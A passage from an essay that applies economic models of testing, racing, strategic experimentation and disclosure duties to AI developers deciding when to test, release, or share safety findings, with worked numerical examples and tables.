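Hauk and Hurkens conclude that a government that assumes firms can see each other's research will expect them to do more of it than they will, and so will tax research too heavily or subsidise it too little. A regulator could make the same error with AI testing if it assumed that developers test partly to impress or deter one another when they can't see each other's work. But the uncertainty in the market they study is about demand, and nobody is harmed if a firm misjudges it, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for safety tests.

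### What effort says about a firm's fears

Developers have reasons for the tests they choose, so a rival that suddenly devotes a large team to one kind of failure may have seen an early sign of trouble. Others who notice this effort can treat it as bad news before there are any results.

Suppose a developer and its rival face the same risk, and the rival has private information that puts it at either 0.1 or 0.4. The developer considers the two equally likely, so its own estimate is 0.25, which is low enough to release. A test costs 0.2, and the rival has a liability of 2. The rival tests if the risk is 0.4 but releases without testing if it is 0.1, because a test is then worth only 0.15 to it. When the developer sees the rival begin testing, its estimate therefore rises to 0.4, and it should run its own test or wait instead of releasing.

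If the rival then releases, the estimate falls to 0.14, which is still higher than the 0.10 it would have been if the rival had released without testing. The tested model is riskier because the rival only tested when it was worried.

That comparison depends on the rival being careful. A careless developer, one that bears little of the harm, will skip the test whatever it believes. If the rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, an untested release leaves the risk at 0.20, and the tested model looks safer again. So a developer can't interpret a rival's effort without knowing something about its incentives. A company with a record of careful testing might reasonably skip a test that an unknown company should run.

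Testing effort shows rivals which failures a developer is worried about, so the developer may want to hide what it is working on. It could run a broad set of tests so that the important one doesn't stand out, or give the work to a team with an uninformative name. Even a developer that intends to publish all its findings may prefer to hide what it is testing until it does.

Developers may also exaggerate their effort. Rivals can count staff or tests more easily than they can judge how many failures those tests would catch. Suppose a rival claims a detection rate of 75% but the true rate is 25%. A developer that follows the rival's release expects an average gain of 0.57 but actually gains nothing on average. If the rival's tests could not catch any failures, the developer loses an average of 0.2.

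A rival can sometimes believe a firm's claim about testing without proof. In the earlier example with a risk of 0.3 and a test cost of 0.3, a firm whose rival stays out earns 0.10 by releasing untested and 0.25 by testing, so it has no reason to bluff. If the test cost more than 0.45, the firm would do better to make the claim without testing, and the rival would need some proof.

### When firms see capability instead

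Seeing a rival's test for a shared failure gives a developer evidence about its own model, whereas seeing how powerful the rival's models are mainly helps it judge how close the race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery, Park and Trager, models a race in which each side can gain speed by giving up safety and a disaster would affect everyone. It compares cases in which capabilities are unknown, known only to their owner, or public.

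Making testing effort visible to rivals has two opposing effects. Competitors who discover that they are far apart have less reason to compete, so they can be safer, but those who find they are almost level may skimp on safety to get ahead.

In an extreme case, performance is capability minus safety, the better performer always wins, and the winner's safety, between 0 and 1, is the probability that no disaster follows. If each side cares only about winning, the weaker one abandons safety. The stronger one can then raise its safety to the size of its lead and still win, so a lead of 0.9 means a 10% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance.

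Armstrong and colleagues found in 2016 that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race between AI developers more dangerous than private knowledge does. Emery, Park and Trager show that this holds only if the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. If luck plays a larger part, public knowledge does more to calm the race and makes everyone better off. The danger also grows when more of the risk comes from the loser's system, because each side then relies on the other to be safe.

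A single evaluation can reveal both a shared risk and a developer's progress relative to its rivals. If a developer reports that its model can find serious flaws in software, rivals learn about a danger that their own models may soon pose and how far ahead or behind they are. The report may therefore encourage them both to test more and to develop their models faster.

### Hidden progress and the pace of development

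Developers can slow down together only if they can tell when a rival speeds up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means developing exactly as fast as safety knowledge advances.

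Firms use new models internally before they deploy them, so each sees its rival's progress only after a lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can build a lead before anyone notices. Its rival may then start racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead. A longer lag makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

The table applies their formulas to one set of their illustrative values, with a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time, and safety advances half as fast.

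| Rate of disaster while capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Visibility matters only at intermediate levels of risk. When the risk is low, firms race even if they can see each other almost immediately, and when it is high enough, fear of disaster restrains them even if they see nothing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator placed inside each company could report on models before deployment and so shorten the lag before rivals see each other's effort. This would make pacing possible more often but would not guarantee it, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

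Both firms in this model know how great the risk is. In practice they would have to learn it, partly by testing for shared failures. If the tests persuaded both firms that the rate of disaster was 0.9 rather than 0.6, they could tolerate a lag about seven times as long. Reassuring results could instead end the restraint.

Faster detection can also undermine restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, considers firms that can stop permanently but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. A firm may stop at once and hope its rival does too, or keep going until it learns that the rival has stopped. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, highlights the paper's finding that faster detection makes waiting more attractive. If the firms have only moderate trust in each other, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop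 early, but it restores that equilibrium once detection is fast enough. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium.

Publishing research has a stronger effect than letting rivals observe progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its research adds. Developers then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the paper's illustrative calibration, this stretches a period of rapid progress from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Real publication is delayed and incomplete, so it would achieve less.

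Monitoring how much computing power developers use for safety would not have this effect, because they could still race in secret on capability. Even a rule that made every developer use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe in the same calibration only to about 54%.

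## Testing first, releasing first or waiting for a rival to release

A developer can also learn about a shared risk by releasing its model, or by letting a rival release first. Public use exposes failures that tests miss, and a serious public failure is hard to hide, so rivals learn from it without testing or releasing anything themselves. In the running example, a single firm does equally well by testing first or releasing immediately. With two firms, the choice also depends on what each gains from being first and what it could learn by watching the other.

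### Two firms and two periods

Choi and colleagues give each of two firms the same choice their monopolist had. A firm can release its model in the first period and withdraw it if it proves unsafe, or test it first and decide in the second period whether to release it.

Each firm keeps its test results private, but both see whether a released model is safe. A firm that waits can therefore use both its own test result and the outcome of its rival's release. Testing is free here, so the figures below leave out the test cost of 0.2.

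Firms that enter the market together again split the profits and the liability equally. If one firm releases a safe model early and the other joins it in the second period, the first keeps more than half of the market, a share called k. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to the data the early firm collects from its users, the possibility that it uses its better model to speed up work on the next one, and the chance that its customers find it costly to switch. They also cite an argument by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright that the data advantage can be weak if rivals can get similar data or if extra data soon stops helping.

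The payoffs are simplest when the risks are identical, because one release then shows both firms whether the risk is real. In the formulas below, δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. The last column assumes a prior risk of 0.4, a liability of 2, a detection rate of 0.75, a first-mover share of 0.7 and equal weight on both periods.

| What the firms do at first | Payoff of the firm | Example |
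|---|---|---|
| Both release | ½[(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL] | 0.20 |
| The firm releases, its rival waits | (1 − λ)(1 + δk) − λL | 0.22 |
| The firm waits, its rival releases | δ(1 − λ)(1 − k) | 0.18 |
| Both wait | ½δ[(1 − λ) − λL(1 − β²)] | 0.125 |

A firm that waits while its rival releases takes no risk. It enters only if the rival's model proves safe, and then gets 30% of the market.

### Who goes first

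Releasing is the better choice at a prior risk of 0.4, whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, the firm gets 0.22 by releasing and 0.125 by waiting. If the rival releases, it gets 0.20 by releasing too and 0.18 by following later. The outcome changes quickly as the risk rises:

| Prior risk λ | Both release | Release while rival waits | Wait while rival releases | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
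| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.125 | Both release |
| 0.42 | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.174 | 0.106 | One releases |
| 0.45 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.165 | 0.078 | Neither releases |

At 0.42, each firm would release if it expected its rival to wait, and wait if it expected its rival to release. One firm therefore releases first, and the other follows if that release goes well. Since the risks are identical, a second early release would reveal nothing new, and their joint profit is 0.32 whether one or both release early.

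At a prior risk of 0.45, neither firm wants to release first. If one did, the two firms would earn 0.20 between them, compared with 0.16 if both wait, but the first firm would get only 0.035 of the 0.20. If the follower paid the first firm 0.05 to release, both would earn more than if they both waited. Choi and colleagues use the term "insufficient entry" for this outcome, where an early release would increase joint profit but each firm waits, hoping to learn from the other's release. In the example, it occurs at prior risks between 0.43 and 0.47.

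The firms jointly gain from early release partly because they keep their test results secret. If they instead pooled the results of two tests with independent errors, waiting would be worth 0.26 to each firm at a prior risk of 0.42. Neither would then release early, and the chance that an unsafe model reaches the public would fall from 42% to under 3%. Early release would give the higher joint profit only if the prior risk were below 0.35.

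"Insufficient" here refers only to the firms' own profits. Suppose an unsafe release does total harm of 8, of which the firms bear 2, and consumers get no benefit beyond the price they pay. With private tests that catch 75% of failures, society is better off if both firms wait whenever the prior risk is above 0.18. At a prior risk of 0.45, each firm's reluctance to go first lowers the firms' profits but protects everyone else.

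### When better tests lead to a race

Now suppose that the test catches 95% of failures instead of 75%.

| Prior risk λ | Both release | Release while rival waits | Wait while rival releases | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.260 | 0.331 | 0.189 | 0.279 | Both release |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.261 | Both release, or both wait |

When the probability that a model is unsafe is 0.37, each firm gains by releasing, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. An unsafe model reaches the public 37% of the time, compared with less than 4% if both firms had waited and tested.

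The race starts because a firm can gain by releasing before its rival. A firm that releases alone loses 0.11 on average in the first period. But if the model is safe, the firm will have 70% of the market in the second period instead of half, which is worth 0.126 on average. This gain outweighs the loss even if the test is perfect.

At 0.40, the average first-period loss is 0.20 and the gain from pre-emption is only 0.12, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. If it expects its rival to release, it would bear only half the loss, 0.10, by releasing too, but would give up 0.12 by waiting, because it would get 30% of a safe market instead of half. Each firm may therefore release only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out.

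The next table gives the ranges of prior risk that lead to each outcome, with everything else unchanged.

| Detection rate β | Both release early | Between the two limits | Neither releases early | Joint profit favours early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Below 0.41 | One releases | Above 0.43 | Below 0.47 |
| 0.85 | Below 0.41 | – | Above 0.41 | Below 0.41 |
| 0.95 | Below 0.39 | Both or neither | Above 0.41 | Below 0.36 |
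| 1 | Below 0.38 | Both or neither | Above 0.41 | Below 0.33 |

Better tests never increase early release in this table. They make waiting much more valuable to the two firms together, but change the firms' behaviour less. The highest risk at which a firm will match a rival's release stays at 0.41, because neither firm uses the test once one has released. Even a perfect test doesn't prevent the race when the prior risk is 0.35. Both firms release immediately, although they could wait one period and then release every safe model and no unsafe ones.

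When the risks are identical and the periods count equally, the firms can err towards releasing too early if the first-mover share k is above 1/(2β²), and towards waiting too long if it is below. For a race to the bottom to occur, the first firm would have to keep 89% of the market with a 75% test, but only 55% with a 95% test.

### When the rival's release doesn't settle the question

If failures are only partly shared, a rival's release tells a firm less about its own model. A firm that waits may then enter after a rival's safe release and still cause harm, or enter after a rival's failure because its own test was clean. For a firm that waits while its rival releases, the expected payoff is

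δ(1 − k)[P(both safe) − (1 − β)L·P(only own unsafe)] + δ·max{0, P(only own safe) − (1 − β)L·P(both unsafe)}.

The first part comes from entering the market alongside a rival whose model is safe. The second comes from the firm having the market to itself after the rival's model fails, and it is zero if the firm would then stay out.

The payoff if both release early is

½(1 + δ)·P(both safe) + (½ + δ)·P(only own safe) − ½λL,

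and the payoff of a firm that releases while its rival waits is

(1 + δk)·P(both safe) + [1 + δ(β + (1 − β)k)]·P(only own safe) − λL.

The table applies these formulas to a prior risk of 0.4 and a test that catches 95% of failures.

| Risk correlation ρ | Both release | Release while rival waits | Wait while rival releases | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.288 | 0.325 | 0.386 | Both wait |
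| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.232 | 0.324 | Both release, or both wait |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.261 | Both release, or both wait |

A race becomes possible once the correlation between the firms' models is above about 0.07. The correlation measured between leading models' errors is far higher, at 0.4 to 0.6. Correlated models are more often safe together, so the firms more often share a market in which being first matters.

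A higher correlation between the firms' risks makes releasing alongside a rival more attractive as long as a firm would trust its own clean test over the rival's failure. Once it would trust the rival's failure instead, it can learn by waiting, and a higher correlation makes waiting more attractive. With the 75% test and a prior risk of 0.45, both firms wait if the risks are identical. If the correlation is 0.5, it is also an equilibrium for both to release, because each firm can learn less about its own risk from its rival's experience.

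A firm can have a reason to let its rival release first even if their risks are unrelated. Choi and colleagues point out that a rival that releases early may fail and leave the market. If being first brings little advantage, the firm may prefer to wait, though it would learn nothing about its own model from the rival's failure.

The general results assume that the liability equals the profit from a safe model and that the two periods have equal weight. If the first firm keeps 70% of the market, a race to the bottom can occur at prior risks between 0.50 and 0.58, and insufficient entry can occur between 0.58 and 0.73. Above 0.73, no firm releases early, and none should. Whether a distortion occurs within these ranges depends on the accuracy of the test and the correlation. The results also assume that when there are two equilibria, the firms reach the one they both prefer. Without that assumption,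 races driven by the fear of missing out can occur much more widely.

### What early release assumes about harm and profits

Early release looks attractive in this model largely because a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI system after one period, with no further harm. If the system instead stayed in use and did the same harm again in the second period, firms in the example with identical risks and a 75% test would release early only if the prior risk was below about 0.26, compared with 0.43 when withdrawal works. A developer that publishes its system's weights can't recall every copy, and someone who has learned from a system how to make a weapon will still know it after the company shuts the system down.

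The model also assumes that an unsafe release always causes visible harm in the first period. If the harm appeared in that period only half the time, an apparently successful release by a rival with an identical risk would lower a firm's estimate of the risk from 0.4 to 0.25, compared with 0.14 after a clean result from the 75% test. A release may therefore reveal less than a test when failures are rare or slow to appear, and a firm that follows its rival onto the market can misjudge what the rival's release showed.

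Finally, the model assumes that the two firms share customers without cutting prices. In an extension, Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profits slightly while benefiting consumers. Firms then have less reason to release early, but their joint interest in early release falls more than each firm's gain from pre-empting the other. As a result, the race to the bottom occurs under a wider range of conditions in the main case they examine. The effect on insufficient entry is mixed. They don't analyze the effects of a severe price war.

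### Waiting for others to experiment

In the two-period model, one release is enough to settle the question immediately. Many questions take longer, and firms must decide how long to keep trying. Economists study this decision with a "two-armed bandit", named after a slot machine. One arm pays a known amount and the other an unknown amount, and a player can learn about the second only by pulling it. In the version Bolton and Harris studied, each player also learns from the others' pulls, which creates the free riding described earlier.

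*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) simplified the problem by assuming that the risky arm is either good for every player or bad for every player. A good arm pays out at random times and a bad one never does, so the first success proves that the arm is good. Until then, everyone grows steadily more pessimistic. The paper's examples are health authorities trying out a new drug and oil companies deciding whether to explore a new site, where the first discovery would lead every company to drill. AI developers could be in a similar position with a new method of making agents safe, if it works either for all their models or for none.

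Suppose the players think at first that the new method has an even chance of being good. A good method earns twice as much on average as the old one, and successes arrive at the same rate at which the players discount the future. Keller and colleagues give a formula for when players who cooperate should stop. It also determines how often they abandon a method that would have worked:

| Number of players | Belief at which they should stop | Good methods abandoned, if players cooperate | Good methods abandoned, if each decides alone |
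|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 9% | 50% |

The more players there are, the more valuable a success would be, so they should persist for longer. But when each decides alone, they stop at the same belief as a single player would. This holds in every equilibrium where players respond only to the current belief and switch between the two arms a limited number of times. Whoever makes the last attempts has no one left to encourage, so they do no more than a single player would.

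The simplified model lacks the encouragement that Bolton and Harris found. A player will keep experimenting to encourage others only if its efforts make them more likely to experiment later and their experiments are useful to it. In this model, only a success would encourage them, and after a success there is nothing left to learn. Encouragement can return when a success leaves some doubt. For example, a restricted release that causes no trouble doesn't prove that a developer's model is safe, but it may persuade rivals to run similar trials, whose results would help that developer.

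Keller and colleagues also found that one player can't do all the late experimenting while another waits, so the players have to swap roles at least once. They learn faster if they share the work more equally. If they take smaller and smaller turns, with no last turn, they can learn almost as much as they would by cooperating. With this pattern, a player that skips its turn is worse off, because beliefs don't change enough for the others to start their turns.

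Free riding also depends on how players respond to one another's past behaviour. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2020) shows that the usual trade-offs come from assuming that players act only on the current belief, not from the nature of the game itself. Developers that meet repeatedly and remember who did their share might therefore do better than the table suggests.

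Players may experiment more if they can see one another's choices but not the results. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) studies two players who take turns. When one keeps using the risky arm, the other suspects that the first has had a success and becomes more willing to try the arm again.

For example, suppose that each attempt costs 1 and a good arm succeeds one time in five, with a prize of 10. The players start with an even chance that the arm is good, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. Without a success, they should stop after seven attempts in total, but they stop after five if the results are public. If the results are private, they make at least five attempts, and in equilibria without randomisation they may make up to twice as many as they should. By analogy, a rival that keeps a new kind of product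 on the market may encourage a developer to go on trying, even though the rival has had no more success.

### Learning while someone else may act first

In those games, nobody loses customers by being second. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) instead considers firms that compete to act first and cannot see each other's research or actions. Each firm can pay for information about whether a risky action will succeed, and then either takes it or chooses a safe alternative. The first firm to take the risky action gets more. An AI developer is in a similar position when it commits to a launch that rivals won't hear about for months.

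A player working alone would research until it was confident enough to act. A player with a rival also becomes more confident about the project as it finds nothing wrong, but it worries more that the rival has already acted. In equilibrium, players who research therefore stop at random times, so that neither can plan to act just before the other.

How one player's research affects the other's depends on their initial beliefs about the risky action. When they are very doubtful about it, one may drop out and leave the research to the other. When they are somewhat less doubtful, each researches more if it expects the other to research for longer, because the other is then less likely to act first. When they are fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which both immediately choose at random between the risky and the safe action, without learning anything. This equilibrium exists even if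 information is free, because learning takes time and the rival could act first.

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) finds that firms may not make fewer mistakes by telling each other about the failures they find when the winner takes everything. In the paper's model, several firms consider the same project, which is either good or bad for all of them. If it is bad, each firm may discover a failure at a random time, and each failure becomes public with a given probability. Only the first firm to invest can earn anything.

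In the paper's example, two firms consider a project that has an even chance of being good. Investing costs 0.7, and a good project returns 1. If the project is bad, each firm discovers a failure at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. When failures always become public, the firms invest after about 0.53 units of time without bad news. When failures always stay private, neither firm invests before 1.06 units, because a firm that invests first faces the winner's curse.

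When failures are public, the first investment comes sooner but is no more likely to succeed. Because the firms are competing, they invest as soon as they think the project has a 70% chance of being good, whether or not failures are public. That chance is just enough to cover the cost, so they make no profit on average, and 30% of the projects they invest in are bad.

This conflicts with the earlier result that two firms greatly reduce the chance of an unsafe release by pooling their tests, because that example held the release dates fixed. Which result applies to AI depends on how much a developer gains by being first and how freely it can change its release date. Choi and colleagues describe the winner-take-all race as an extreme case of their model, in which the risks are identical and the second firm earns nothing. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that more disclosure can help, up to a point,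 if the second firm can still earn something and the firms differ in how openly they report failures.

They also consider a planner who worries more about failure than the firms do. In the winner-take-all race, this planner would prefer failures to stay private, because secrecy makes the firms wait longer. That reasoning is relevant to AI models whose failures mainly hurt outsiders. But in this race secrecy only delays the harm, and the probability that some firm invests in a bad project stays at 21%.

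### Evidence from laboratories and drug companies

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had participants play a game in which they learned about a common unknown from one another's experiments. The participants did free ride, and their behaviour was consistent with doing so for strategic reasons. An earlier version (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2018) describes the experiment as a test of Keller and colleagues' model and reports strong support for the prediction of strategic free riding.

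Some participants experimented alone while others waited, and they often switched between the two arms rather than experimenting until they reached a fixed level of pessimism and then stopping. This resembles the model's prediction that players take turns as pioneers and free riders. Hoelzemann and Klein used six games with different random outcomes, all drawn in advance, and analysed each game separately to see which patterns appeared in individual games as well as in the average.

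Such an experiment is useful for isolating free riding because players in the game lose nothing by being second. For the same reason, it can't show whether people would still wait if a rival could take most of the market. Unlike an unsafe release, the participants' mistakes also harmed no one outside the game.

Drug development offers some evidence, since companies there both race their rivals and learn from them. As Bobtcheff and colleagues describe it, Joshua Krieger found in 2021 that when a company drops out of a race to develop a drug, rivals with projects based on similar technology become more likely to abandon theirs. If the rivals cared only about being first, losing a competitor should have made them keener to continue. The bad news about the shared technology seems to have mattered more. But drug companies have to report their clinical trial results to regulators, and they can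 follow one another's progress fairly accurately. An AI developer may see only that a rival has postponed its model, and can learn less from that.

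## Why a developer may prefer not to find out, or not to tell

A rival that postpones a model without explaining why may be hiding what it found, or may have chosen not to look. Every developer has to decide whether to look for a failure and, if it looks, whether to tell anyone what it found.

If nobody else is watching, a firm can ignore a test result, so it loses at most the cost of the test. But when other people act on what the firm knows, it can benefit from choosing not to learn. Economists call this choice strategic ignorance. For example, a court may punish a firm more heavily for releasing a model it knew was dangerous, and employees who have seen a failure may press their managers to delay.

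In the running example, a test is worth 0.4 and costs 0.2. Suppose the firm also has an older model on the market, built in the same way, and bears none of the harm the older model causes. If the firm finds a failure in the new model, it must repair the older one at a cost of 1. The test finds a failure 30% of the time, so the duty to repair lowers the test's value to 0.1. This is less than the test costs, so the firm doesn't run it. If the repair cost more than 1.33, the firm would turn down even a free test.

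A firm is especially tempted not to test its model when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an unsafe model brings in as much money as a safe one, and the firm pays only 0.5 for the damage. It still earns 0.5 from an unsafe release, so it would release the model whatever a test showed. But if its staff or a regulator would block a model with a known failure, the firm would lose 0.15 on average by testing, even if the test were free.

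### When firms must publish what they find

A duty to disclose test results can discourage firms from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe this as a paradox, in which a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that the 1985 model assumes free testing. If sellers may keep quiet, buyers assume that a silent seller ran the free test and disliked the result, so the seller does best to test and publish. If sellers must publish whatever they learn, buyers can believe that a silent seller never tested, and they treat its product as average.

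*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that must pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Customers bear the harm, and when a firm is silent, they can't tell whether it has learned of a danger or has learned nothing.

A small version of their model uses the prior risk of 0.4 and assumes that the test catches every failure. Customers differ in how much they want the product, and an unsafe product does as much harm as the keenest customer would gain from it. If demand is linear, a firm's profit is the square of the probability customers assign to its product being safe. The firm earns 1 if customers are sure the product is safe and 0.36 if they know only the prior risk.

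| Share of firms that test | Risk that customers see in a silent firm, without a duty | Value of a test without a duty | Value of a test with a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Half | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

If firms have no duty to disclose test results, a firm that gets bad news can keep quiet and go on selling to customers who think it may not have tested. Customers also suspect firms that haven't tested of hiding bad results, which gives those firms a reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell prove that a test is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory.

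If a test costs 0.3, no firm tests under a duty to disclose, and every firm tests without one. Customers then learn every result without the duty, because only a firm with bad news would stay silent. After subtracting harm and testing costs, society gains 0.60 per firm without the duty and 0.54 with it. But if half the firms can't afford to test, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that didn't test. The gain without the duty then falls to 0.49, so the duty is better. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that either rule can be better, and they found no simple condition that determines which.

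They gave each firm a different product with an unrelated risk so that one firm's disclosure would not affect the others. But when AI developers share a risk, what one discloses does affect the rest. A duty to publish would give rivals more chance to free ride, but it could also stop them from releasing a model with a failure that another developer had already found.

### When a duty does less damage

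In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose has no effect on testing if firms are strictly liable, meaning that they pay for all the harm their products do, however careful they were. Customers then expect full compensation, so news about the risk doesn't change what they buy. Liability for negligence doesn't have this effect, because firms take the care that the law requires and pay nothing, which leaves customers as worried as before. Strict liability would be hard to apply fully to AI, because a disaster could do more damage than a developer could pay for.

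The duty to publish also matters less when a firm needs the test for its own decision. In the running example, the firm can't profitably release its model without a null result. Having to publish the result doesn't change that unless rivals, customers or officials react to it.

Governments can also require the tests themselves, but they may not know which ones to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules that require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. A list of required AI tests could similarly miss a failure that nobody had thought of when officials wrote the list.

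Society sometimes loses nothing when firms test less. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are allowed to hide bad news have too strong an incentive to investigate, because they can profit from good news even if it doesn't help anyone make better use of what they are selling. In Shavell's model, requiring sellers to disclose what they learn corrects this, but buyers may need to be allowed to keep quiet, since they would otherwise have too little reason to learn anything useful.

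Bar-Gill and Porat show that the result for sellers depends on buyer and seller starting with equal knowledge. Their example is a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the house. If the buyer could repair the damage, the owners with the strongest suspicions should pay for a survey. But under a duty to disclose, those owners avoid surveys and hope buyers will assume their houses are average, while owners of sound houses commission surveys to set themselves apart. A developer whose engineers already doubt a model is like the suspicious owner, so a duty to disclose may discourage the tests most likely to find a problem.

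Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a duty to disclose that applies only after the sale. It discourages investigation less than one that applies beforehand, and the buyer still learns about the problem and can repair it. For an AI model, customers might learn of a failure after they sign a contract but before they start using the model.

Heavier penalties for hiding information can also reduce disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) finds that sellers disclose less often when the damages rise or when they are more likely to be caught. This is plausibly because buyers who expect compensation if a seller has hidden something will pay more to a seller who stays silent.

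Firms can also limit what they learn by choosing a coarse test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. If a developer reports only that its model passed a test for dangerous abilities, a rival with a slightly more capable model can't tell how close the developer's model came to failing.

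### Which results to hide from a rival

Rivals also react to test results. Suppose two firms share a market and an identical risk of 0.4, and only one has time to test. If it publishes a null result, it attracts a competitor, just as visible testing can, and the value of its test falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which only covers the cost of testing. A firm that had to publish would therefore gain nothing by testing, while one that could keep the result private would have the market to itself, unless its decision to release its system was enough to reassure the rival.

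Whether a firm would rather hide good news or bad news depends on what the rival would do if it heard nothing:

| Identical prior risk λ | Rival's choice if it hears nothing | Effect of publishing a null result | Effect of publishing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Releases | None | Keeps the rival out |
| 0.4 | Holds back | Brings the rival in | None |

Developers therefore have a reason to hide reassuring results about risks that worry everyone, and alarming results about risks that others think are small.

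Suppose the prior risk is 0.2 and the firm finds a failure. If it says nothing, its rival releases an unsafe model and loses 2. The firm might later pick up customers worth 0.5 from its damaged rival. But the failure could also cost the firm 0.8 if it led governments to halt releases or customers to lose trust in every developer. In that case, the firm would gain 0.3 by warning its rival.

If the rival has a 75% chance of finding the failure itself, the warning is worth only 0.075. A small drawback, such as the embarrassment of admitting a fault in its own model, could then be enough to stop the firm from warning the rival. If several developers have found the same failure, each may leave the warning to the others.

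A public warning can also help attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) discusses this problem in software security, where announcing a repair helps attackers work out what the flaw was, and the repair protects only the users who install it. AI weakens this argument for silence, because as searching for flaws comes to take almost no effort, attackers will find them whether or not anyone announces them.

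### Letting rivals repeat a mistake

Firms also hide failed research. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that can work on two lines of research, one of which may be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end doesn't tell its rival, because it benefits when the rival keeps working on that line.

For example, suppose two developers are trying a new method for making agents safe, and one discovers that it can't work. That developer switches to an older, reliable method, and the first to finish a product with the older method will earn 1. If the developer tells its rival what it found, each has an even chance of finishing first. If it says nothing, the rival wastes another 0.1 on the new method and starts late, so the developer's chance rises to 70%. Staying silent therefore raises the developer's expected payoff by 0.2 and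 lowers the rival's by 0.3.

Akcigit and Liu also find that firms abandon the risky line of research too early. A firm that hears nothing from its rival can't tell whether the rival is still trying or has secretly given up, so it may drop a method that would have worked.

If a developer hides that a safety method fails, the harm could go beyond a rival's wasted resources. A rival that doesn't discover the failure may release a model that relies on the method.

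### Selling the answer

In the dead-end example, the rival would pay up to 0.3 for the news, and the developer would accept anything above 0.2. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2026) studies when such a sale can benefit both firms. It defines τ as the seller's loss divided by the buyer's gain from a better decision. Here τ is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. If τ is 1 or more, no price can leave both firms better off, and the seller should withhold the information.

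The null result in the shared market is exactly at this limit. Publishing it lowers the tester's payoff by 0.2 and raises the rival's by 0.2. If the two firms also cut prices to compete, the tester would lose more than the rival gained. If they served separate markets, τ would be zero, and selling the result at any price up to the rival's gain would benefit both.

Even when a sale is possible, the seller doesn't know how much the buyer has already learned. Suppose the buyer must choose between two actions, and the right one earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. There is a 30% chance that the buyer is 60% sure which is right, so the answer is worth 0.4 to it. Otherwise it is 80% sure, and the answer is worth 0.2.

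The seller can charge 0.2 and sell to either kind of buyer, or charge 0.4 and sell only to the unsure one. If the firms don't compete, the lower price gives the seller a higher expected profit, 0.20 rather than 0.12. Once competition is strong enough that τ is above 0.57, the higher price is better for the seller, so a buyer that is 80% sure doesn't buy and still has a 20% chance of being wrong. Falconer and colleagues prove that, in general, stronger competition never raises the buyer's overall chance of deciding correctly and may lower it.

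The seller in the model commits to its prices before it learns the answer. A developer that found a dead end and then offered to sell the news would reveal most of it by making the offer. To avoid this, it would have to offer its results for sale before it knew what they were.

### Why a rival may not believe a warning

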